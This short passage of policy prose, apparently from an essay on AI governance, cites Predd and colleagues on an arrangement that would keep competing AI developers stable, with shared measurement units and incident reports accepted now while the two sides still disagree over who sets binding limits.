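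Predd and colleagues offer a goal that both sides of this argument might accept: an arrangement that keeps competing actors stable enough to develop AI well. It requires neither a shared theory of victory nor a central planner. People who trust decentralised coordination could support common units of measurement and prompt incident reports, because separate actors adjust better when they know what the others are doing. Those who worry about the gaps could accept the same steps as groundwork for binding limits. The two sides would still disagree about who should set those limits and how much evidence of danger a government needs before it can order a company to stop.
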